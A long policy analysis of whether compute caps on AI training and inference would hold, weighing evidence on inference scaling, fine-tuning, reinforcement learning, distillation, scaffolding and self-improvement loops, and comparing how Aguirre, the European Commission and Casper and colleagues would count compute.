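These estimates predate reasoning models. A more recent paper, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), tests Ord's claim on public benchmark results. Ruiloba Portilla did the work as a fellow at MIRI, though the conclusions are his own. To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with around 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with around 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. He estimates that saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference. That is about 0.7 orders of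 training per order of inference, which matches Ord's figure almost exactly. But the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, which implies a rate nearer 0.9. Both rates fall within the range of the earlier estimates.

This is one score on one benchmark, and most of the training figures for commercial models are outside estimates. Ruiloba Portilla also counts tokens rather than operations. A model with fewer weights uses fewer operations per token, so the smaller models probably needed even less inference compute to make up for their smaller training runs than his figures suggest. Ansari (2026) goes further in *Beyond Training*, claiming that 10^24 FLOP of training plus heavy inference may do what otherwise takes 10^26. By Ord's rule, that would need about 700 times the inference. Ansari gives no measurements to support the claim.

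### How long the exchange lasts

Ord's formula gives a slope with no end point, which he calls the main limitation of his argument. Many methods of using more inference reach a plateau, after which further inference does not improve performance. Running a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times its usual inference might waste most of that inference.

Villalobos and Atkinson found the same limit in 2023. Each method they studied worked only over a certain range. Repeated sampling could replace three orders of magnitude of training compute when a computer could check the answers, but only one when checking took substantial resources. In at least some cases, they found that the gains from two methods added up in full. They believed this was unusual, since methods that work in similar ways can interfere with each other, and they expected combinations to save up to around two to three orders of magnitude.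 Ord's example needs 2.8 orders of magnitude, which is near the top of what they thought possible in general and well within reach only for tasks such as programming and formal proofs.

Plateaus have since shifted to larger budgets. AISI writes that until recently many models stopped improving early in a long task because they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake. Since November 2025 the newest models have made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. McFadyen and colleagues considered a model to have plateaued when a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. By that test, all ten models tested on AISI's short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, and all six tested on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million. On FrontierMath the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled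 off earlier than most of their successors. On HealthBench every model had levelled off by 16,000 tokens.

Ruiloba Portilla finds that scores plateau in every half-year of releases he examined, and concludes that a given amount of training puts an upper limit on what inference can add. His data don't fully support that conclusion, because a score that cannot exceed 100% has to flatten eventually, whatever the model's real ability. He also left out repeated sampling, as he acknowledges, and had too little data once he sorted models by training, tokens and date at once. His finding that scores generally peaked at higher token counts over time seems safer, and it implies that any upper limit has been moving.

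Agents can also keep improving while each additional token helps less. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents for up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or making a program run faster. They compared the agents with the simplest alternative, independent attempts at the same problem, and proved how fast the best result improves as attempts are added. Suppose one person makes n independent attempts and another makes m. Each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the odds that the first person made it are n to m. Elo ratings, the scale that chess players use, express odds of ten to one as a gap of 400 points. Making ten times as many attempts therefore always gains 400 points.

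Several of the four agents beat this rate early on, but at the largest budgets all four had fallen below it on results pooled across the 14 problems. At that point, new attempts would have used the tokens better than continuing the old ones. On one packing puzzle, Liu and colleagues split 100 million tokens across three sessions and scored 264 points higher than in a single long session. On one programming-contest problem, the agents' scores levelled off over runs of up to 72 hours, while the ten best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook them.

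The 400 points can overstate the improvement, because Elo depends on which of two answers is better and not on how much better it is. A thousand attempts will usually beat a hundred even when the difference is trivial, so the rule does not imply that enough sampling will produce an ability the model lacks.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test on unsolved mathematics that shows both effects. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 that he thought important and hard. Five models each got one attempt per problem, with $300 of computation and 72 hours, and had to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check it. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model in the test, solved two, for $218 and $247. The other four solved none.

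Epoch then gave Astra larger budgets and varied the set-up. The benchmark run had solved two problems for roughly $20,000. All the attempts together solved five for more than $220,000, about eleven times as much. Each successful attempt on the three new problems cost between $363 and $1,384, so the original $300 limit had hidden some of Astra's ability. Another 172 attempts on the other 63 problems solved none of them. Epoch warns that the extra attempts were not systematic. Part of the budget also goes into translating proofs into Lean, and the translation can be far longer than the original proof. An 18-page proof of an earlier Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines of code.

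Some of the problems behind those 63 failures have been solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a running tally, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a batch of proofs that OpenAI released that month. A finished proof does not show how much computation went into finding it, so we can't tell from the tally whether more computation or a better model made the difference.

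The effect of a training cap depends on why newer models make better use of large inference budgets. If the reason is more training compute, a cap on training also limits how much inference compute a model can use productively. If the reason is better technique, such as reinforcement learning that teaches models to use long reasoning, a capped model could acquire the same skill. Comparing successive releases cannot separate these explanations, because the releases differ in both training compute and technique.

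Ruiloba Portilla has one comparison that comes closer. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, and the larger used about nine times as much training compute. It scored higher at every inference budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each extra token. The smaller model gained more per token on some benchmarks, which tended to be easier. Ord's rule values a tenfold increase in inference equally for every model, so it would overstate a capped model's gains on hard tasks. However, these gains per token are estimated from only two settings of reasoning effort per model, which is thin evidence for a point so important to the case for a training cap.

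### Which tasks gain most

Ord expects inference to help most where a computer can verify the answer, where people need slow, methodical thought, and where the task takes people a long time. Newer evidence mostly supports this. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests on Humanity's Last Exam, models that were told whether each answer was right gained 25 points from repeated attempts, while models without that information gained 9. AISI's results fit the idea that more computation helps most when an agent can test its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit.

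AISI also found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task grew almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. An hour-long task took millions of tokens, and a week-long task took billions. The finding covers only hacking and software tasks, which varied widely around the trend. If the trend holds, a limit on tokens per task would in effect limit the length of the tasks an AI can finish.

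Defenders may gain less than attackers from more inference compute. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses finished runs on two security benchmarks to estimate what agents would have achieved with smaller budgets. On Cybench, which tests attacks, success rose with the budget. On BOTS v1, which tests defence, extra spending brought no meaningful improvement, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score with fewer tokens and less money than some other models. This is only one comparison, and the results may differ because BOTS v1 gives an agent fewer ways to check its progress.

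Still, this pattern weakens the hope that plateaus will make a training cap safe. The results of writing code, finding weaknesses in software and proving theorems are easy to check, and advocates of a prohibition worry about the first two tasks. Villalobos and Atkinson suggested in 2023 that companies might use heavily amplified models to speed up their own AI research.

### How much computation the gain takes

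If Ord's example works exactly as he describes, the extra computation is small. A model with 10^11 weights that trains on 1.7 × 10^12 tokens uses about 10^24 FLOP. At two operations per weight per token, a plain answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, and 10,000 times as much is 2 × 10^18. An H100 running at its rated speed would finish in a little over half an hour.

Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s would allow 50 such answers every second. It would also allow much longer runs. Liu and colleagues let their agents use 100 million tokens. Even if the chips had to process every token from scratch, a model with 10^12 weights would need 2 × 10^20 FLOP, which a company at Aguirre's limit could perform in two seconds.

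So even if all four steps of the argument hold, they do not support a rate cap as high as Aguirre's, which would barely reduce this kind of gain. A cap that prevented it would have to restrict what one chip can do for one user in an afternoon. MIRI's draft would not cover such a chip, because it would require monitoring only for clusters larger than 16 H100s. A limit on computation per task would also depend on how people use a model, which Ord thinks is a poor basis for a threshold.

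The other remedy is a lower training cap. Ruiloba Portilla's advice also points towards this, since he thinks training thresholds should allow for the gains that inference can give. By Ord's rule, a model that should stay below the level of one trained with 10^24 FLOP, even after a 10,000-fold increase in inference, could use only about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP in training. Miotti's treaty starts to regulate systems just below that, at 10^21 FLOP. A cap that low would forbid most of the models that people now use.

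### Many fast copies

A rate cap better addresses a different worry, which is that the chips used to train a model can run a great many copies of it as soon as training ends. According to Ord, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimated in 2024 that there could be millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Even if each copy were no better than a good researcher, a million of them could do far more research than any existing laboratory, and testing a single copy would not reveal that capacity.

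Chips used to get smarter answers from a model can't also be used to run more copies of it or run them faster. If a model needs 100 times more inference for each task, the same chips can run 1% as many copies, or the same number 100 times slower. Ord thinks this would soften the impact of the first human-level systems. They might cost more than human workers for a while, which would give governments time to study them.

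That interval may be short. Ruiloba Portilla cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year, with a median of 50. His own median estimate, for the cost of running a set of benchmarks called the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, is a factor of 73 a year, though another way of averaging gives 27 once he removes an outlier. If prices fell by a factor of 50 a year, then in little more than a year an answer that used a hundred times as much inference would cost what a plain answer costs now.

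Aguirre's cap limits the number of copies only loosely. It allows a model with 10^12 weights to produce 50 million tokens a second, enough for a million agents that each produce 50 tokens a second, far faster than anyone types. Real chips run well below their rated speed, so chips that reach the cap on paper would run fewer agents. The limit is roughly at the low end of Amodei's "millions".

How dangerous the copies would be depends on whether they can divide the work. They can in hacking, because each target is a separate task, and at AISI's average of about $10 a run, a thousand attempts cost $10,000. On a single hard problem, copies of one model may share the same blind spots, as Astra's 172 failed attempts on Erdős problems suggest. McFadyen and colleagues also found that splitting a budget across parallel attempts helped least on tasks where the agent works step by step in an environment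 that keeps its state. AI research can be only partly divided, since a laboratory can run many experiments side by side but has to wait for some results before choosing the next ones. None of these experiments tested a large group of equal copies against one better model, so there is much less evidence that many copies could substitute for a better model than there is for the gains from longer reasoning.

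The number of copies also grows faster than the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the growth of agentic inference capacity at 4.6 times a year, against 2.6 times for computing capacity. If the difference comes from running agents more efficiently on the same hardware, the number of agents could still rise by about 80% a year under a fixed cap in FLOP/s.

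## How far can fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and scaffolding raise a capped model?

Besides running a finished model for longer, people can improve its performance by training its weights further, teaching it with the outputs of a stronger system, or building better software around it. A training cap that accounts for longer reasoning might still be too high if these methods add large gains of their own.

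### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to measure the gains from post-training techniques. They collected published results for tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and better fine-tuning data. The results came from different tests, and ten more points on a mathematics test may be a larger or smaller improvement than ten on a reading test. So for each technique they estimated how much more training compute a model would need to do equally well without it. If a model trained with C FLOP reaches a certain score with the technique, and a model without it needs C′ FLOP of training to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

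Toolformer is a small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. Its base model took 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps, each on 128 texts of 1,024 tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that comes to about 10^19 FLOP, or roughly 0.1% of the original training. Toolformer then beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train, about 20 times as much as the base model, so the gain on these tests is more than 20. On translation, Toolformer showed no significant improvement even with a translation tool, so the gain there is 1.

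The table gives five of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues examined.

| Technique | What it does | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Inference per task | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Fine-tunes a model to use tools | about 0.1% | unchanged | over 20 on some tests, none on translation |
| InstructGPT | Trains a model to follow instructions | about 0.3% | unchanged | over 130 on some language tests, none on many others |
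| Minerva | Fine-tunes a model on carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 10% | unchanged | over 67 on hard mathematics, about 5 on easier tests |
| Orca | Fine-tunes a small model on a larger model's answers | about 2.5% | unchanged | about 10 on a range of tests |
| LATS | Searches through possible actions with agent software | none | about 80 times | over 10 on a programming test |

Most of the techniques surveyed had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 brought this finding to governments and put the typical gain at about five times, although five was a lower bound for most techniques.

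The individual estimates are uncertain. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and people who publish a technique tend to test it where it works well. The measure is also unreliable where extra training barely helps, because a small improvement can then seem equivalent to an enormous increase in compute. This produced an estimate of 1.2 million for Minerva on a mathematics test. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these figures implausibly high. When they estimated the gain from step-by-step reasoning again with newer models, it was much lower.

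They also had almost no data on the effect of combining techniques. They suspected that returns diminish, since multiplying the separate gains would quickly give absurd totals. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, a follow-up, concluded that the data were insufficient and that combinations in particular needed experiments.

*Humains-Junior* (2025) found that fine-tuning and scaffolding improved a model much more together than separately. It tested a model with 3.8 billion weights on 500 questions about factual accuracy, and the model initially scored 55.0%. Adding a scaffold that directed its reasoning raised the score to 58.5%, which could have been chance, and fine-tuning alone left it at 55.0%. With both, the model scored 72.7%. Presumably the fine-tuning taught the model to use the scaffold. This is one small model on one task, but testing the fine-tuned model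 without its scaffold would have missed the gain.

### Training the weights further

By 2026, organisations outside the leading laboratories were doing far more than light fine-tuning. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the information company Thomson Reuters, working with Imperial College London, continued training the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B. The team had no more than three dozen engineers and scientists and never used more than 368 chips at once.

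The first step, putting more text through the model as in pre-training, took 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Training on pairs of better and worse answers took another 5 × 10^21 FLOP. Reinforcement learning took 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP, including the computation for other models that graded the answers. The total was about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about 15% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 and more than four times the ceiling on post-training in MIRI's draft. The chips for the final run cost under $450,000.

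The average score across 24 benchmarks rose from 73.0 to 78.5, one point below Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues say this is equivalent to up to seven months of progress at the best-funded companies. But over half the rise comes from two benchmarks. Political neutrality, where the score rose from 51.5 to 97.3, accounts for about a third, and handling long texts for another sixth. Most of the benchmarks test legal, tax or journalistic work, and Thomson Reuters built many of them itself. On a public test of legal agents, which is work the company cared about, the score rose from 70.6 to 85.7. The mathematics score fell slightly, and the coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9.

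The fall in coding is somewhat reassuring about a training cap, because coding is closer than tax law to the abilities that advocates of a prohibition fear. However, the team was not trying to improve coding, and a team with the same budget that was trying might have succeeded. Ansari, drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists fine-tuning an existing model among four ways to get frontier abilities while staying below a training threshold. Two of the others, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a smaller model into a larger one, also let a developer build on existing work.

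Changing how a model behaves takes far less computation than making it more capable. Before the main project, the Thomson Reuters and Imperial team adjusted the values of the same Qwen model with 5 × 10^20 FLOP, about a thousandth of the computation used for Thomson. This raised its political neutrality score to 85.3 but lowered its score on the legal agent test from 70.6 to 56.3.

How far post-training can raise a model's capabilities still seems to depend on how much compute went into pre-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares models trained with different amounts of compute and estimates the best performance developers have reached at each level after post-training. This best performance rises quite steadily with pre-training compute, more steadily than the scores of the base models. The gain from post-training varies by task.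 A cap on pre-training compute would therefore still limit capabilities somewhat, even if every developer used the best post-training methods now known. However, the estimates only cover what developers have achieved so far, and the best performance at each level may rise as they spend more on post-training.

### Reinforcement learning compute

Most of the extra spending goes on reinforcement learning. In 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimated that OpenAI used about ten times as much compute for reasoning training on o3 as on o1. If that pace had continued, reinforcement learning would have reached the frontier of total training compute within about a year. Its growth would then have had to slow to the overall rate of around fourfold a year.

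The leading companies do not publish the figures that would show whether this happened. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an industry newsletter, attribute the major gains of the preceding months to increases in reinforcement learning compute. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used more compute to post-train its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pre-train the base model. According to the blog, no other laboratory has plainly said that it did this. Thomson's developers publish their figures, and reinforcement learning made up 44% of the compute they added.

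Experiments on very small models suggest that the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning grows with total compute. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, that share rose from about 20% for models with 50 million weights to about 28% for models with 680 million. Extrapolating to a model a thousand times larger would be risky. But the trend matches what the laboratories appear to be doing, and it means that a cap covering only pre-training would leave a growing share of training compute uncapped.

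In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's benchmark results to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Developers could make such increases because they started from a very low base, but he expects further increases of this size to become impractical soon.

As a rough example, suppose a developer pre-trains a capped model with 10^24 FLOP and begins with 10^22 FLOP of reinforcement learning. Raising the reinforcement learning to 10^24 FLOP, a 100-fold increase, would roughly double the total compute. Ord estimates that this is equivalent to ten times more inference, which by his exchange rate is equivalent to about five times more pre-training. The developer would therefore gain more than by using the extra compute for pre-training. The next 100-fold increase would give another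 factor of five but require 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times as much as the pre-training run. A ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would stop the developer after the first tenfold increase, which is equivalent to only about twice as much pre-training.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance grows during reinforcement learning, and described it with curves that rise and then level off. This is another reason to expect limits, but each curve applies to a given training recipe, and a better recipe may have a higher plateau.

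Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees with Ord that, on tasks a model can already do given enough inference, compute often improves performance more when spent on inference than on reinforcement learning. But it says that the data on reinforcement learning are thin and that developers have probably become much more efficient at it since o1 and o3. It also argues that reinforcement learning can enable a model to do tasks that no amount of inference would have let it do before. If so, a developer could use reinforcement learning to raise the point at which a capped model stops benefiting from longer reasoning, and measuring reinforcement learning by how much inference it replaces would understate its value.

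### Distillation from a stronger system

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Orca's developer had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer millions of questions with detailed explanations, then fine-tuned a 13-billion-weight model to imitate the answers. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the fine-tuning took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP and brought Orca roughly level with ChatGPT in a broad range of subjects. They think ChatGPT took about ten times as much compute to train as Orca, with a range of 4 to 24 times, though OpenAI never published the figure.

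The 2.5% in the table excludes the compute used to generate the teacher's answers. Generating six million answers of about 1,000 tokens each with a model of 10^12 weights would take 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, six times as much as the fine-tuning itself. The 2.5% also excludes the compute used to train the teacher, on which distillation depends. Davidson and colleagues note that distillation cannot improve the largest existing models because there is no better teacher. Chen and colleagues avoided large-scale distillation because a student typically cannot surpass its teacher.

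Under a prohibition, distillation would let weaker models catch up with the strongest existing ones, but would not by itself advance the frontier. The change could still be large, because a developer who obeys MIRI's training ceiling could distill from the many open-weight models already above it. Distillation also means that a model's own training compute may be a poor guide to the computation behind its abilities. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment in a debate about how fast algorithms improve, concedes that some of the apparent efficiency of models such as Qwen comes from distillation, though nobody in that debate knows how much.

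### Scaffolding

Scaffolding requires more compute at inference. LATS, the agent in the table, proposes five actions at each step, reflects on the results and searches up to eight steps deep, which takes about 80 times the inference compute of a single attempt. On a programming test, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4, which had only a few worked examples to help it. Davidson and colleagues could not calculate a compute-equivalent gain for most agents, because a language model without scaffolding cannot browse the web or run a program, and no amount of extra training would let it match an agent that can.

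Comparing one agent with another avoids this problem. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, LATS scored 71 and an earlier agent design, ReAct, scored 32. Davidson and colleagues estimate the compute-equivalent gain at about 400 but call this very uncertain because it rests on only two data points.

A test that uses only one agent design can therefore badly understate what a model could do with better software. But LATS also uses more inference than the earlier designs, so part of its lead may come from the extra computation.

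More scaffolding does not always help. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that when capable models build machine-learning systems, adding scaffolding (a "harness") such as search trees, separate planners or teams of workers to an ordinary coding session helped little and often made the results worse. The paper's hypothesis is that developers now train models inside such sessions, so the models already know how to plan, recover from errors and decide when to stop. This fits one result in *PostTrainBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can post-train other models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 17.1% with Anthropic's own software and 17.3% with an open-source alternative.

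If that hypothesis is right, reinforcement learning now provides some of what scaffolding used to, and a cap on post-training could limit it. Models that predate this kind of training may have more to gain from good scaffolding, or may be too weak to use it well. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefited more from enhancements than smaller ones, which suggests that a lower training cap also reduces what scaffolding can add.

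### Turning inference into training

A model trained on another model's outputs cannot easily surpass that model, but a model can improve by training on outputs it produced with much more inference than usual. Ord illustrates this with AlphaGo Zero, the program DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go.

AlphaGo Zero began as a neural network with random weights. For any position, the network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The program can play on these estimates alone or use them to guide a search through moves and countermoves, which calls the network thousands of times and finds better moves. The program played 25,000 games against itself with search, then trained the network to predict the moves the search had favoured and the results of the games. The new network played better without search than the old one had, and a search guided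 by the new network was stronger still. The program then repeated this cycle of amplifying the network's ability through search and distilling the result into its weights.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to none. Its Elo rating levelled off at 5,185 after 40 days, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without any search, the final network still rated 3,055, about the level of a professional. Ord puts the number of training rounds at 1,960, but the 4.9 million games he cites would make only 196.

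Search and distillation both contributed a great deal. The program was rated 2,130 Elo points higher with search than without it, which corresponds to odds of about 200,000 to one in favour of the version with search. But the network without search had also improved from random play to professional strength, because of inference the program ran during training.

A laboratory could try the same with a language model. It would let the model reason at length or make many attempts, train it to produce the good answers directly, and then repeat the process with the improved model, which would reason better. If this worked, the final model would be stronger without using more inference when customers ran it. A cap on the inference that a company sells would not limit this process, because all the extra inference happens before release. A cap on training that counted only the computation used to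 change the weights would leave out most of the computation. This is the strongest reason to treat the two caps together.

Such a cap could miss most of the computation. Suppose a model with 10^11 weights works on 25,000 tasks per round, the number of games AlphaGo Zero played per round. It generates 10,000 tokens for each task, then trains on a final answer of 1,000 tokens. If generating a token takes two operations per weight and training on one takes six, a round uses 5 × 10^19 FLOP for inference and 1.5 × 10^19 for training. If the model makes ten attempts at each task and trains only on the best, inference takes 97% of the computation.

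With one attempt per task, 196 rounds would take about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, well under MIRI's ceiling for post-training, and 1,960 rounds would take 1.3 × 10^23, just over it. A rule that counted only the training part would permit both. So would Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, since a company running at that speed would finish the longer version in about 21 minutes. A limit on total compute could restrict the loop if it included the inference inside it. Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP includes that inference but is far too high to restrict either version.

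### Could a capped developer make the loop work?

Sixteen H100 chips, the most that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, could perform the shorter version in under ten days at their rated speed. So if language were as easy as Go, the need for compute would not protect a training cap. But Ord is unsure whether loops of this kind work for language models at all. The process might soon reach a plateau, need a larger network for each new round, take too long, or require years of engineering. It might also work only for mathematics and programming.

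Go suits reinforcement learning unusually well because every game ends with a clear winner, a signal that most language tasks lack. In the Thomson project, other language models graded many of the answers, and progress was uneven. During the first stage of reinforcement learning, scores for general legal reasoning kept rising, scores for drafting rose and then partly fell back, and scores for transactional work soon levelled off. According to the newsletter Big Technology, models trained by reinforcement learning also tend not to generalise well to new situations. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues point out that even AlphaGo Zero improved in jumps followed by plateaus.

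Research takes far more money and compute than the final run. Thomson's final run cost $450,000, about 1% of the estimated $40 million for the whole programme, which also covered staff, experts and reusable infrastructure. For Olmo 3, experiments and failed runs took most of the GPU-hours. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that laboratories with little compute are unlikely to find new methods faster than those with a lot, and observes that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. If so, a cap would slow the discovery of a working loop as well as its use. But a cap on the size of each run does not limit the number of runs a company makes, so slowing discovery depends on also limiting total chips or research, as MIRI's draft would.

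Small laboratories can also copy methods that large ones have found. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was expensive to discover, but the Allen Institute now publishes a full recipe for it. A prohibition would therefore do more to delay undiscovered methods than to stop people from using published ones.

AI agents might eventually do the research themselves, which would weaken the argument that relies on a shortage of researchers. When *PostTrainBench* had agents post-train other models, several agents built on open-weight models produced models that did about as well as the untouched base model or worse. On a four-choice science test, almost all the agent-trained models did worse than guessing. The agents were built on models from 2025 or very early 2026, though, so these results are probably already out of date. In a post listed under Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Ho and Whitfill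 argue that the wider debate over whether AI could speed up its own improvement without more chips relies on weaker data than most people realise and needs experiments.

If a laboratory did make such a loop work, outsiders might not learn of it for some time. Ord notes that the computation would count towards the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, but by his reading the Act requires oversight only once a company deploys the model. Until then, the company could keep running the loop while the public judged AI by the last model the company had released.

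## How would a rule count the compute behind an AI's output?

An AI system's answer depends on computation done when it responds and on computation done months earlier, perhaps for a different company. A legal limit must specify which of this computation counts. Existing law gives little guidance for inference. Ansari compared the main compute thresholds and found that they all attach duties to training, not inference. In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre describes a method that covers both training and inference.

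### From a reply back to its sources

Aguirre starts with a single output, such as a chatbot's reply, and looks for every earlier computation that could have changed it. These computations form the reply's compute causal graph. The graph includes the arithmetic that produced the reply, the model's training, the preparation of the training data and any computation that went into the prompt. If part of the input came from another AI system, the graph also extends back through that system. It stops wherever a person made a significant change to the input.

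A company must count any earlier computation that had a physical route to the output, unless it has a clear reason to believe that the computation made no difference.

Aguirre uses the graph to define three quantities:

- **Training Compute** is all the computation in the graph of a neural network, including data preparation and fine-tuning.
- **Output Compute** is all the computation in the graph of one output, including the Training Compute of every network that contributed to it.
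- **Inference Compute Rate** is the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs.

Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP applies to Output Compute, and his cap of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to the Inference Compute Rate.

### A chatbot reply

Suppose a chatbot has a Training Compute of 10^25 FLOP and uses 50 billion weights to generate each token. (Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token, and these are called the active weights.) At two operations per active weight, a token takes 10^11 FLOP and a reply of 1,000 tokens takes 10^14. The Output Compute is 10^25 + 10^14 FLOP, nearly all of it from training.

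If the chatbot uses 10,000 times as many tokens for the same question, the reply takes 10^18 FLOP, but the Output Compute rises by only one part in ten million. By Ord's rule of thumb, that much extra inference can be equivalent to 2.8 orders of magnitude more training compute. So for an ordinary user's question, the cap on Output Compute in effect limits training and hardly limits longer reasoning.

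This happens because Aguirre adds up raw operations. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues suggest adding weighted logarithms of training and inference compute instead, which they call straightforward but imperfect. Ord's rule has the same form. Suppose a regulator gave inference 0.7 times the weight of training and wanted no reply to score higher than one from a model trained with 10^27 FLOP using an ordinary amount of inference. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP could then use about 700 times the ordinary amount of inference per reply. Such a measure would be sensitive to long reasoning, but the regulator would have to define an ordinary reply and choose a weight from a wide range of estimates.

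### A fine-tuned model and a distilled model

For a fine-tuned model, Aguirre adds up the compute used to train the original model, fine-tune it, and prepare the fine-tuning data. For Olmo 3 Think, base training and post-training together come to at most about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The total would be the same if a different company had done the post-training.

The law has been less clear about fine-tuning. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), compute used for fine-tuning probably counts towards the threshold in the EU's AI Act, but President Biden's executive order did not specify whether it counted. The US Commerce Department's proposed rule to carry out the order, published in the Federal Register (2024), would have defined training to include fine-tuning.

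For a distilled model, Aguirre counts the training of both the student and the teacher. If a developer uses 10^26 FLOP to train a teacher, 10^23 to generate answers with it, and 10^24 to train a student on those answers, the student's Training Compute is about 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act let developers leave out the compute that trained the teacher. Under those guidelines, the same student's total would be about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold of 10^25. The guidelines are not legally binding (European Commission, *General FAQ*), but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

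Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, call this kind of omission the distillation loophole. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which they say DeepSeek produced partly by distilling its stronger model R1. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out the compute that trained R1. DeepSeek had built R1 on the V3 base model, so their training histories overlap. Because Aguirre's graph is a set of computations, the shared base should count only once.

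Casper and colleagues agree with Aguirre about teacher models but disagree with him about failed experiments. Aguirre would not count the compute used to train models that people then rejected on their own judgement. Casper and colleagues would count all the compute the developer used on the way to the final system, because a narrower rule would encourage developers to move work outside the count. For the Olmo 3 family, including the experiments and failed runs would make the total more than five times larger.

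Aguirre's exclusion also makes the count depend, oddly, on whether a program or a person picks the best model. If a program trains twenty models and automatically keeps the best, all twenty belong to the graph, since a different result in any of them could have changed the winner. But if an engineer picks the same winner from the same scores, only that model counts.

The table compares the three sets of rules. Some entries for Aguirre follow from his definition of the graph rather than from an explicit statement.

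| Computation | Aguirre | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training of the model that the developer started from | Counts | Counts | Counts, unless the model was free and open |
| Training of a teacher model | Counts | Left out | Counts, unless the model was free and open |
| Private synthetic data that the developer generated and threw away | Counts if a program did the selecting | Counts | Counts |
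| Failed training runs | Left out if a person rejected them | Left out if they only taught people something | Counts |
| AI-written text on the open web | Counts, back to the last significant human change | Left out | Left out |
| Work done only for safety | Counts if it could change the output | Training counts, testing does not | Left out |
| Answering users | Counts | Left out | Left out |

The row on web text shows how hard it would be to apply the causal graph literally. Developers train models on web text, some of which other models wrote. Under a literal reading, a new model's Training Compute would include the Training Compute of every earlier model whose writing is in the data. The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. Aguirre's worked example avoids the problem by assuming that people created all the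 data.

Aguirre wants estimates at first and exact totals later, while the Commission and Casper and colleagues rely on estimates throughout. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. Casper and colleagues would accept reasonable estimates if the developer explains them in an itemised report that outsiders can audit. They point out that a developer who buys answers from another company's model often cannot know how much compute went into them. They would estimate that compute from the price, and would also set a separate threshold for cost.

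### What 10^20 FLOP/s amounts to

Reaching the rate cap takes about 100,000 H100 chips, which would draw 70 megawatts at NVIDIA's limit of 700 watts each. On those chips, a model with 50 billion active weights could generate up to 10^9 tokens a second, enough to write about ten thousand novels every second or run ten million streams of 100 tokens a second.

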